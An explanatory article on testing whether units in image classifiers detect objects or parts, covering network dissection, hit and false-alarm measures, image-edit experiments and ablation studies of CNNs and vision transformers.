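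Some selection is expected because the objects that units detect are related to the scenes the network predicts. Zhou and colleagues counted how many units of their scene network detected each kind of object. The counts correlated at 0.54 with how common each object was and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for recognising a scene. For example, a unit that detects airplanes probably exists because airplanes help to identify airfields.

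A unit cannot learn to follow a class in a network trained without classes. In 2017, Bau and colleagues dissected AlexNets trained on unlabelled data for tasks other than classification. Few of their units matched objects, but a network that had learned to reassemble jumbled pictures had a unit that matched heads with an IoU of 9.1%, and one that had learned to add colour to grey pictures had a head unit with an IoU of 5.6%. Head units can therefore develop without class labels, though a similar unit in a classifier may still follow the predicted class.

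### Dissecting newer vision models

Hand-drawn marks limited the early studies to a few datasets. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) instead uses a segmentation program that can mark any concept a user types in. The paper sorts each unit's activations into five ranges and names each range separately, combining up to three concepts in a name, such as "cat or dog, and brown". On pictures of scenes that also had hand-drawn marks, the automatic marks gave slightly higher average IoUs for the range of strongest activations. But in that range, the names from the two kinds of marks shared only 56% of their concepts, though some differences were slight, as when "CD player" became "video player".

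Testing units on unfamiliar pictures can produce misleading matches. Their bird classifier, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 units in the layer they examined, had learned only to tell bird species apart. When they dissected it with hand-marked pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes, some units still matched "pool table" with an IoU of 32.8% or "car" with 22%, both far above the usual cut-off. A threshold or range set from the test pictures will always make some part of them count as strongly active, even if the unit responds much more strongly to birds. The tester can avoid this by setting the threshold on pictures like those the network trained on and keeping it for the unfamiliar ones.

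La Rosa and Gilpin also named unit 19 of the bird classifier twice from the same activations. Its name described kinds of bird when the list of concepts contained species, colours and shapes, and parts of those birds when the list contained body parts. A published name such as "wing" may therefore mean only that the list contained parts. To find out whether a unit is object-level or part-level, a tester has to include both kinds of concept in the list, and then check pictures that contain the object without the part.

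In a vision transformer, each patch's activations can draw on every other patch, so a unit may be active away from the object it responds to. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects several vision models to a language model and measures how accurately the features' positions match the content of the picture. With the small language model Gemma 2 2B, the score was 0.927 for DINOv2 but only 0.201 for CLIP. In one CLIP example, a "cat" feature was active on a patch far from the cat. A low IoU in CLIP is therefore weak evidence that a unit does not detect an object or part. A safer test is to check whether the unit is active anywhere in the picture and to compare pictures with and without the object or part.

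Better part labels are becoming available. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) uses a dataset that labels 194 kinds of part on 16 kinds of object, and converts the labels from pixels to a transformer's coarser patches. One patch can then contain several parts, so small neighbouring parts such as an eye and an ear may be impossible to separate. *PARTONOMY* (2025) presents a dataset with over four times as many part labels as PACO, a widely used earlier dataset.

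Methods that don't use labelled regions cannot replace these datasets for this purpose. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) names units in vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, which needs only unlabelled pictures and a list of words. CLIP-Dissect compares a unit's activations on whole pictures with how well each word fits those pictures. If nearly every picture of a dog shows its head, "dog" and "dog's head" will fit almost the same pictures, and the method has no information about position to distinguish them.

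Much of the newest work studies sparse autoencoder features instead of units. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) examined a 40-layer DINOv2. Most features in layer 24 were active either for a single class or for many unrelated ones, while later layers had more features that covered related classes, such as orcas and grey whales. Like the networks that learned from unlabelled data, DINOv2 doesn't predict a class that its features could follow, but the names given to those features may still be too narrow. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a DINOv2 feature that seemed to stand for cars also covered a van.

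Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features from CLIP and DINOv2 to labelled attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, and to labelled objects in everyday scenes. They compared whole pictures, not regions, and counted a feature as present whenever its activation was above zero. Groups of up to three features matched the labels better than single features did. This may be because an autoencoder splits "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, and neither matches well alone.

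They also found that an untrained autoencoder, with random settings, matched the labels better the more features it had, because there were more candidates for each label. So they subtracted its score from the trained autoencoder's. Network dissection would benefit from the same control, since a layer of 2,048 units also has more chances of a lucky match than a layer of 256. Even after this correction, a good match did not guarantee that a feature responded to the attribute itself. For one common type of autoencoder, the match with bird attributes kept improving as the number of features grew to 2,048, but the features' response to pictures in which only the matched attribute had changed peaked at a much smaller number and then fell sharply.

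## Counting hits and false alarms

A name such as "bus" implies that a unit is active when a picture contains a bus and inactive otherwise. The 60 pictures that activate the unit most are poor evidence of this. They can all show buses even if the unit misses most buses, and at a threshold low enough to catch the rest, the unit may also respond to thousands of pictures of other things. To measure the unit's reliability, a tester has to set a threshold and count both missed buses and false alarms.

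### Six ways to score a unit

Once there is a threshold, every picture is a hit (object present, unit above the threshold), a miss (object present, unit below), a false alarm (object absent, unit above) or a correct rejection (object absent, unit below). Four measures use these counts:

- Recall, or the hit rate, is the number of hits divided by the number of pictures with the object.
- Specificity is the number of correct rejections divided by the number of pictures without the object. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity.
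- Informedness is recall + specificity − 1, which is the same as recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit whose activity is unrelated to the object.
- Precision is the number of hits divided by the number of hits and false alarms together, so it is the share of alarms that are right.

Top-60 precision is the precision at a threshold that only the 60 strongest pictures exceed. It comes from the rating study by Zhou and colleagues, in which the raters decided which pictures fitted a unit's theme. Class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS, needs no threshold. For a class A, it is

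(μ(A) − μ(not A)) / (μ(A) + μ(not A)),

where μ(A) is the unit's mean activation on pictures of the class and μ(not A) is its mean on all other pictures.

Suppose 50 of 50,000 pictures show a school bus, the same proportion as in ImageNet's validation set. A unit is active on 80% of the school bus pictures and 1% of the others, which gives 40 hits and about 500 false alarms. Its mean activation is 10 on school bus pictures and 1 on the others. The last column of the table shows the same unit on a set in which half the pictures show a school bus.

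| Measure | 50 school buses in 50,000 pictures | Half the pictures are school buses |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Informedness | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CCMAS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Precision | 0.07 | 0.99 |

Only precision depends on how common school buses are, so informedness better describes the unit itself. Precision is more useful to someone who sees that the unit is active and wants to know whether the picture contains a school bus. On the original set, that person would be wrong 93% of the time if they assumed it did.

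Top-60 precision depends on how many pictures the set contains. With 40 hits, it cannot exceed 40/60, or 0.67. On ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 pictures per class, the same unit would have about 1,040 hits, which could fill all 60 places.

The number of alarms also helps show whether the unit follows the network's prediction. A reasonably accurate network predicts "school bus" for about 50 of the 50,000 pictures. A unit that is active on 540 pictures must be active on at least about 490 for which the network predicts another class, so at this threshold it cannot simply be following the "school bus" prediction.

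### Monarch butterflies in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied all six measures to the same units. They ran ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and recorded 233 units in the last convolutional layer and 4,977 in the next two layers, which have 4,096 units each. For each unit, they searched for the class and threshold that gave the highest informedness. For top-60 precision, they replaced human ratings with the share of the 60 pictures that came from the most common class.

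The measures gave very different results. In the last layer before the class scores, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a top-60 precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers separated a class perfectly from the rest. Gale and colleagues also measured what share of a class's pictures activated a unit more strongly than any picture from another class did. The highest share in the network was 8%, for a unit that responded to monarch butterflies and had a top-60 precision of 0.97.

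Unit 1199, in the layer after the last convolutional one, had a top-60 precision of 0.98 and a CCMAS of 0.92. It counts as a monarch detector by the usual cut-off of 0.75 for top-60 precision, but 72 of the 1,241 monarchs in the set did not activate it at all.

| Threshold | Monarchs above it | Other pictures above it | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation above zero | 1,169 | About 120,000 | 94% | About 17% | About 1% |
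| The 60 strongest pictures | 59 | 1 | 5% | Almost 0% | 98% |

Informedness is highest, at 0.82, at a threshold between these two. The CCMAS is high because the unit did not activate on more than 80% of the pictures that weren't monarchs, which lowers its mean activation on them. The mean on monarchs was 39.2, so a CCMAS of 0.92 implies a mean of about 1.6 on the other pictures. On the roughly 120,000 of those that did activate the unit, the mean was about 10.

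Gale and colleagues report that, at the threshold with the highest informedness, over 99% of the pictures that activated this unit were not monarchs, and that the corresponding share was at least 96% for every unit they examined. They call this share a false-alarm rate, but it is 1 minus precision. The distinction matters for their best unit, which had an informedness of 0.91 for monarchs. Its false-alarm rate in the usual sense cannot be higher than 9%. (With so few false alarms, the share of its alarms that were wrong cannot be higher than about 98% either, slightly below the 99% they give.)

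Much of that share comes from the rarity of the class. Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the pictures, so even if a unit had a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, 86% of its alarms would be false. Choosing the threshold by informedness raises the share further, because informedness gives recall and the false-alarm rate equal weight however rare the class is. The 8% figure has the opposite problem, because a single picture out of 720,000 can determine it, such as a photograph labelled "daisy" with a monarch on the flower. To allow for this, Gale and colleagues repeated the measurement with 5% false alarms and got similar results.

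They accept that how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, which means its recall and precision are both above 50%. They don't test this directly, since they report recall at a precision of 100% or 95%, and precision at the threshold with the highest informedness. It would be useful to also report the best recall at a precision of 50%.

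They conclude that convolutional networks trained to classify images do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The results strongly support a narrower claim, that no unit they examined reliably signals a single ImageNet class. The results are also evidence against units that exactly follow a single prediction. Every picture in the set was correctly classified, so a unit that was active exactly when AlexNet predicted "monarch" would have had perfect recall and no false alarms. They found no such unit, even in the last layer before the class scores.

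### Three units that others had named "bus"

The AlexNet results don't show whether a more modern network would do better, or whether the researchers scored units on the right concept. Gale and colleagues therefore took three units that already had a name, each of which was the best match for buses in its network according to network dissection. ImageNet has three kinds of bus (school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses).

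| Unit | Mean activation on buses | Mean activation on other pictures | CCMAS | Top-60 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, unit 494 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| GoogLeNet trained on scenes, unit 824 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16 trained on scenes, unit 320 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

All three units were more active on buses on average, but none reached the 0.75 cut-off, and none of the 60 pictures that activated unit 494 most came from a bus class. The two methods may disagree partly because they used different pictures. Dissection can only compare a unit with objects that someone has marked, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many things that may activate the unit more than a bus does.

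Crowded pictures may also make the units look worse than they are, since a response to a bus behind a traffic light counts as a false alarm if the picture is labeled "traffic light". These units are still stronger evidence against published names than the AlexNet units are, because other researchers had chosen the name "bus" before anyone counted hits and false alarms.

### When the unit detects something broader

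A unit may score badly on a class because it detects a broader category or a part that many classes share. Suppose a unit detects dogs perfectly. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of dog, so when the unit is scored on "flat-coated retriever" alone, its recall is 100% and its false-alarm rate is 119/999, or 12%. Its informedness is 0.88, and more than 99% of its alarms count as false. The monarch units have similar numbers, so a perfect detector of something broader than monarchs could produce the same results.

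Precision also depends on whether it is measured with raters or class labels. The raters in the study by Zhou and colleagues could name parts, so a unit that responded to the heads of many breeds would have high precision. With the class labels that Gale and colleagues used, the same unit would have low precision because its top pictures would come from many classes. The results from Gale and colleagues are therefore not evidence against the part detectors that Zhou and colleagues reported.

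Gale and colleagues looked for broader categories with a different test. They showed volunteers 100 computer-generated pictures that strongly activate each unit, and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59.3% of the units that compute class scores, but for only 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the layer after it. For unit 183 in the convolutional layer, everyone saw an object and named it "dogs". The photograph that activated this unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor". The test suggests that few hidden units detect whole objects of any kind. It is less informative about parts and patches, because the volunteers had practised answering no when the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture.

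Anyone who claims that a unit detects something broader should name it, label the pictures for it and count again. Otherwise no number of false alarms could count against the claim. A random sample of the false alarms is the best place to look for a candidate, because the strongest ones may again be untypical. The tester should then count hits and false alarms on new pictures. Gale and colleagues accept that unit 1199 responds to some feature that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere, but nobody has yet named the feature and tested it.

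Even with a broader name, a unit for a rare object can have far more false alarms than hits. Unit 150, the airplane unit in a scene network, has a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is equivalent to an informedness of 0.71. If its recall and specificity were both 85.6%, only about 1% of its alarms on ImageNet would be for airplanes.

### Error margins for neuron labels

A unit's name would be more useful with an error rate. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, proposed such a rate for a network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of scene, including streets, highways and skyscrapers. They studied a layer of 64 units close to the output.

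The names came from their earlier paper, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023). For each unit, they searched about two million Wikipedia categories for the one that best separated pictures that strongly activated the unit from pictures that barely activated it. They then searched Google Images for new pictures using that name, and accepted the name if at least 80% of them activated the unit. The test did not limit how often the unit could respond to other things. Unit 43, named "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway), responded to 96% of the pictures found with that name and 85% of those found with other names.

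The 2023 study defines "active" as reaching 80% of a unit's maximum, but its other numbers are inconsistent with this. If 43 of 47 crosswalk pictures activated unit 1 at 8.72 or more, as it reports, the mean would be at least 7.98, but the reported mean is 4.17. The 2024 study lists the same percentages for any activation above zero, and that definition is presumably the correct one.

The error margin is a false-alarm rate, the share of pictures without the object that activate the unit above a given threshold. For unit 43, it falls from 85% at any activation above zero to 58%, 20% and 3% at thresholds of 20%, 40% and 60% of the unit's maximum. A higher threshold also lowers recall, but recall is listed only for a threshold of zero. At a threshold of 40% of its maximum, or 4.36, unit 1 misses more than half of the 47 crosswalk pictures, because half of them had activations of 4.13 or less.

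Requiring several units to be active at once also reduces false alarms. Four units had names that included "skyscraper", and a unit counted as active if its activation was above zero.

| Units that must all be active | Recall on skyscrapers | False-alarm rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99% | 55% | 0.44 |
| 22 and 54 | 97% | 47% | 0.50 |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95% | 29% | 0.66 |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 81% | 13% | 0.67 |

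The group is a better detector than you would expect from any one of these units, but "skyscraper" is also one of the network's ten classes. Adding more units from a late layer may simply bring the group's activity closer to the network's prediction. To find out, a tester would have to count hits and false alarms separately for each predicted class.

The margin is a false-alarm rate, the share of pictures without the object that the unit wrongly detects, but Dalal and colleagues interpret it as the chance that a detection is wrong. For unit 62, "buffet", the margin is 12.4% at a threshold of 20% of the maximum, and they conclude that at most about 12.4% of its detections would be wrong. If 100 of 10,000 pictures showed a buffet, the unit would have at most 84 hits and about 1,225 false alarms, so at least 94% of its detections would be wrong. The 12.4% figure would be right only if about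 half of all pictures showed a buffet.

The margins also varied between sets of pictures. Dalal and colleagues checked them on 1,050 pictures from ADE20K, the collection that supplied the network's training pictures, after paying people to add missing labels. Depending on the threshold, between 13 and 23 of the 33 names had significantly fewer false alarms on ADE20K, but some had more. At the 20% threshold, the rate was 25.8% instead of 12.4% for "buffet" and 16.4% instead of 6.8% for "crosswalk". A further test found that the margins held overall, but it adds little because it included only the names that had already passed.

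An error margin is still better than a name alone, because it shows that "central reservation" poorly describes what weakly activates unit 43. But the margin is usable only with the recall at the same threshold and an estimate of how common the object is.

### Face units and the brain's face region

Neuroscientists face a similar problem because they name brain regions after the category that activates them most. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, compared such regions with units in 35 trained networks. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of five other categories, such as bodies, scenes and objects. All the trained networks had units selective for faces, bodies or scenes, and these preferences held on new pictures. None of the 20 untrained networks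 met this criterion for all three categories.

A unit can have a highly significant preference for faces and still be a very poor face detector. The criterion required a t-value above 7, which would arise by chance less than once in a hundred billion comparisons. But with 288 pictures per category, a unit reaches that value if its mean response to faces is only 0.58 standard deviations higher than its mean response to objects. If both sets of responses follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold halfway between the means gives a recall of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 39%, for an informedness of 0.23.

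Besides average preferences, Dipani and Ratan Murty compared responses to 515 everyday photographs that eight people had viewed in a brain scanner. They averaged each person's activity separately in the regions that respond most to faces, to bodies and to scenes. After correction for measurement noise, the typical correlation between two people was 0.98 for the face region, 0.99 for the body region and 1.01 for the scene region. (The correction can push a correlation slightly above 1.) For the network that matched the brain best, the correlations were lower by 0.32, 0.25 and 0.31.

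The units could still detect faces despite this gap. A unit that gave 1 for every face and 0 for everything else would be a perfect detector, but it would not match a brain region whose response varies from one face to the next. The researchers also averaged over all the selective units in a layer, so a single unit could match the brain better or worse than the average.

The kinds of pictures on which the networks and the brain differed are more informative about object-level meaning. The networks' face units distinguished human faces from animal faces much more sharply than the brain region did, and their body units depended heavily on whether limbs were visible, perhaps because they responded to bare skin. Dipani and Ratan Murty found these differences using one person and one network, then confirmed them on new pictures with seven other people and ten other networks. When they used a different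 set of test pictures to identify face-selective units, they got largely different units.

Names such as "face" may therefore be too broad for some units, just as a breed name would be too narrow for a unit that detects dogs. To check, a tester can count hits separately for human faces, animal faces and faces seen from the side, and count false alarms separately for hands and other bare skin. If a unit has a recall of 90% on human faces and 20% on animal faces, its overall recall will be acceptable when most of the test pictures are of people, but "human face" would be the better name. Whether a selective unit matters to the network's performance is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed. Lado (2025) found little agreement between selectivity measures and the effects of removing face units, while Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and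 function of visual category-selective regions*, found that removing category-selective units impaired specific kinds of recognition.

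## Changing the image and removing the unit

Testing whether a unit responds to a part and testing whether the network relies on the unit need different experiments. In the first, a tester adds or hides the part in the picture and measures the unit's activation. In the second, the tester removes the unit from the network (ablation) and measures the prediction. The two are easy to confuse because both often change the prediction.

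A tester can show the cat and dog network with three perfect part detectors a picture of a cat with all three parts in view. If the tester hides the cat's ears, the ear detector goes from 1 to 0, but the prediction stays "cat" because the other two detectors still fire. If the tester hides the other two parts instead, the ear detector stays at 1 and the prediction becomes "dog". These two edits distinguish an ear detector from a unit that follows the prediction, which the four group means could not do.

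Now suppose the tester leaves the pictures unchanged and fixes the ear detector's output at 0. The network then predicts "cat" only when both other detectors fire, so the share of cats it recognises falls from 89.6% to 64%, while the share of dogs rises from 89.6% to 96%. The ear detector therefore matters for recognising cats. But these figures depend only on when the detector fired before the change and how the network used its output. Any unit with the same outputs would give the same figures, whatever in the picture it responded to.

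### Editing one part of a picture

Suppose a unit seems to detect bird heads. The tester collects pictures of birds with visible heads and some pictures of vans, then records the unit's activation and the network's prediction before and after several edits.

| Edit | Prediction afterwards | Head detector | Bird detector | Unit that follows "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the bird's head | Still "bird" | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
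| Hide an equally large piece of wing | Still "bird" | Stays high | Stays high | Stays high |
| Keep the head, change other things | Now "van" | Stays high | Stays high if enough of the bird remains | Falls |
| Paste a bird's head onto a van | Still "van" | Rises | May rise | Stays low |
| Paste another object of the same size onto a van | Still "van" | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |

The first and third edits are the most informative. Hiding the head without changing the prediction distinguishes a head detector from the other two kinds of unit. Changing the prediction while leaving the head intact distinguishes a head detector from a unit that follows the prediction. If the unit seems to detect a patch of the picture that has no name, the tester can slide a small cover across the picture and note where covering it makes the activation drop.

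In a convolutional network, each value in a unit's map depends on only part of the picture, so the third edit may not test the unit at all. If the tester changes only pixels outside the area that affects the unit's response at the head, that response cannot change, and the unit passes automatically. The edit has to be close enough to the head to affect the unit.

How the tester hides the head can also affect the unit's response. A grey rectangle adds edges and corners that the unit may respond to, while a program that fills the gap from its surroundings may paint in something head-like. The tester can reduce this problem by using two kinds of fill and trusting only effects that appear with both. The second and fifth edits are used to check whether the unit reacts to any disturbance of that size.

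Keeping only the edits that leave the prediction unchanged would bias the result. If the unit helps the network predict "bird", the edits that lower its activation most are also the most likely to change that prediction, so discarding them makes the drop in activation look smaller than it is. It is better to report all the edits, grouped by the resulting prediction, along with the change in the "bird" score.

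### Igloos in corridors

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using labelled concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not". For several scenes, they looked at the units with the largest weights for that class and picked those whose descriptions seemed to have little to do with the scene. They then used the descriptions to design, by hand, edits to a picture that would activate or silence such a unit.

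One unit that contributed to "swimming hole" had the description "water or river, and not blue". Making the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the prediction to "grotto", both in this network and in others trained on the same scenes. A unit that contributed to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", though not consistently in the other networks. Adding a cradle, whose bars resemble railings, to a picture of a street changed the prediction to "fire escape", and adding laundry machines to a picture of a forest path changed it to "viaduct".

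The descriptions helped Mu and Andreas find edits that worked, so the descriptions contain some information about what the network uses. But Mu and Andreas report the network's prediction after the edits, not the unit's activation. The igloo may have changed the prediction through other units that respond to smooth white surfaces. Even if the "clean room" unit did become more active, a unit that merely followed the prediction "clean room" would have done the same, because the part and the prediction changed together.

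Their follow-up experiment, which varied the size and position of the pasted objects, suggests a better test. The network generally kept its original prediction when the object was too small. The attack worked with the igloo at most sizes and positions but was less reliable with the cradle. Pictures with small objects, where the attack fails, are the most useful for testing a unit because the object is present but the prediction has not changed. If the unit is active at a small igloo while the network still predicts "corridor", it is responding to the igloo.

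A tester can also combine the two interventions by pasting a large igloo into the image while holding the unit at its original value. If the prediction goes back to "corridor", the igloo's effect depended on the unit. If it stays "clean room", the igloo also acted through other units.

### Generating pictures from a unit

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, worked in the opposite direction, from a changed unit to a new picture. They generated pictures with StyleGAN-XL, which turns a list of numbers, called a style code, into a picture of any ImageNet class. They ran these pictures through a ResNet-50 and fitted a linear regression to predict each picture's style code from the 2,048 activations in the layer before the class scores. They could then change one unit's activation, use the regression to predict a new style code, and generate the corresponding picture.

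Changing single units altered features such as the size of a mushroom's cap, and it did so for several kinds of fungus. To check thousands of units, they trained a program to divide each dog picture into nine labelled regions, including ears, legs and snout. They then measured how far a unit's effect was confined to one region with

s = (√k − (sum of absolute changes) / √(sum of squared changes)) / (√k − 1),

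where k is the number of regions. If only the ears change, s is 1. If all nine regions change equally, s is 0. If the ears change by 1 and each of the other eight by 0.1, s is 0.63. Most units had low values, but a few changed almost nothing except the ears or the legs.

This is evidence of a link between those units and the parts, but it is indirect. The new picture shows what the regression associates with a higher activation, which may not be what raises the activation in the network. The tester can check by running the new picture through the classifier and measuring the unit again. If the unit's activation has risen as intended and the prediction has not changed, the pair of pictures can serve as an ordinary edit test.

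Wehrheim and colleagues ran the new pictures through the classifier to measure the class probability. They called a unit class-relevant if changing it shifted the probability of the original class by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to several breeds, but no single unit had much effect on the probability of "Border Collie". In one example, varying a shared unit changed the dog's colour and the length of its snout, and could change the predicted class.

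They also generated sequences of pictures that gradually turn one breed into another. The pictures just before and just after the predicted class changed looked the same to the human eye. Comparing these two pictures is a poor test of whether a unit follows the prediction, because activations change gradually even where the predicted class switches abruptly. A unit that tracks the "Chihuahua" score would usually have nearly the same value on both. The tester should instead compare pictures further from the switch, with clearly different class scores, and check that the part still looks the same.

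The method has so far worked only with generated pictures, and Wehrheim and colleagues note that it does not extend to vision transformers. It is therefore best used to suggest what to edit in real photographs.

### Removing the units behind "ski resort"

In an ablation experiment, researchers usually set a unit's output to zero for every picture and leave the rest of the network unchanged. In 2020, Bau and colleagues did this with the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene network. They did not retrain the network, because retraining can let the remaining units compensate.

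For each scene, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on the training pictures. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on new pictures, so that units that ranked highly by luck would not look important. For a single class, they measured balanced accuracy at telling that class from all others, where guessing gives 50%.

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
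|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The first three figures for "ski resort" understate the damage from removing units. A network like this rarely predicts "ski resort" for anything else, so it classifies almost all the other pictures correctly. If the two-way choice is whether the network predicts "ski resort", an accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Removing 4 units reduces this to about 28%, and removing 20 reduces it to about 7%.

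The result was similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The second figure is harder to interpret because a network left with only the 20 units that favour "ski resort" may predict that class for many pictures of other scenes, and two-way accuracy does not show how often this happens. Reporting recall and the false-alarm rate separately would be more useful.

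Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detection by units in this layer is not spurious, because each unit is important to particular classes, as the snow unit is to "ski resort". The ablation is better evidence that the units matter to those classes than that they detect objects. Removing a unit that followed the prediction "ski resort", whatever the picture showed, would also make the network worse at recognising ski resorts.

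Another of their findings is better evidence about what the units represent. The units that matched labelled concepts most closely were important to many classes, while units important to one class or none matched less well. A snow detector should help with several snowy scenes, whereas a unit that follows the prediction of one class should matter mainly to that class. However, a unit that follows a group of related predictions could also be important to several classes.

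Removing units is more informative when the network outputs a picture. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, and the pictures showed walls and windows where the trees had been. A classifier outputs only class scores, so the tester cannot see what was lost.

A tester can calculate the effect of removing a unit from a classifier's last layer without running the experiment, because setting the unit to zero lowers each class score by exactly the unit's activation times its weight for that class. The experiment is informative in earlier layers, where the unit's effect passes through further operations.

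The tester can learn more about parts from an ablation by measuring its effect separately on birds with visible heads and birds with hidden heads. If removing the unit lowers the "bird" score only when the head is visible, the unit contributes information about the head or something that usually appears with it. The two groups should have similar scores before the ablation, because a unit that follows the prediction will also contribute more when the score is high.

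### Bedrooms, youth hostels and overall accuracy

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues reported ablation results that seemed to show that selective units hardly matter. They measured each unit's class selectivity, removed the unit, and recorded how much worse the network did on all test pictures together. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was also no more harmful than removing others. The researchers suggested that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

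In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied by looking at each class separately. In their AlexNet, trained on 365 kinds of scene, one unit in the fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it reduced accuracy by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom", although overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%.

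Both results can be true because overall accuracy is an average over classes. A fall of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes reduces overall accuracy by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy by half a point in every class reduces overall accuracy by 0.5 points, more than twice as much as the bed unit. Ranking units by overall damage therefore favours those that help a little with every class. Zhou and colleagues found that, across the whole layer, removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy more for the class it affected most.

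When a unit was removed, the classes that lost accuracy often matched the images that activated it. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring". In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the three classes most affected by removing a wheel unit all have wheels as an important part. But a unit's selectivity only partly predicted which class would lose the most accuracy. A simple classifier that used each unit's selectivity for every class correctly identified the worst-affected class for 38% of units in new networks, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

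Looking for the worst-affected class can also mislead, because one of 365 classes will always do worst, even by chance. Suppose removing a unit makes 5% of the correct predictions wrong and corrects an equal number of errors, all at random. With an accuracy of 50% and 200 pictures per class, as in the scene dataset, the worst class would typically lose about 5 percentage points. With 50 pictures per class, as in ImageNet, it would lose about 9. The drops for the bed and waterfall units are much too large to be due to chance, but a drop of 8 points in a single ImageNet class could easily be.

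Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five units whose removal most harmed a class reduced its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. They also removed random directions by rotating the layer's activations at random, setting one direction to zero, and rotating the result back. This harmed individual classes less than removing a unit did, so the damage from removing a unit was not just the effect of any equally small loss.

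Differences between the networks probably explain another part of the dispute. Morcos and colleagues mostly used convolutional networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training. They found that it makes units less selective. The bed unit came from a network without batch normalisation. When Zhou and colleagues added it to that network, single units became less important to individual classes. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a stronger effect and also reduced the number of units that matched labelled concepts.

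### Doing without selective units

Ablation can only show what happens when a network loses a unit it has learned to use. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. During training, they minimised

loss = classification error − α × (mean class selectivity),

so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. The classification error here is the usual training loss.

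In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even when selectivity fell to 0.12, accuracy was no worse than in the ordinary network. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested, and strong encouragement lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to about 25%.

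These results mean that a unit's importance in one network is no evidence that the task requires such a unit. They don't contradict the finding about the bed unit, because a network can depend heavily on a selective unit even if another network, trained differently, could manage without one.

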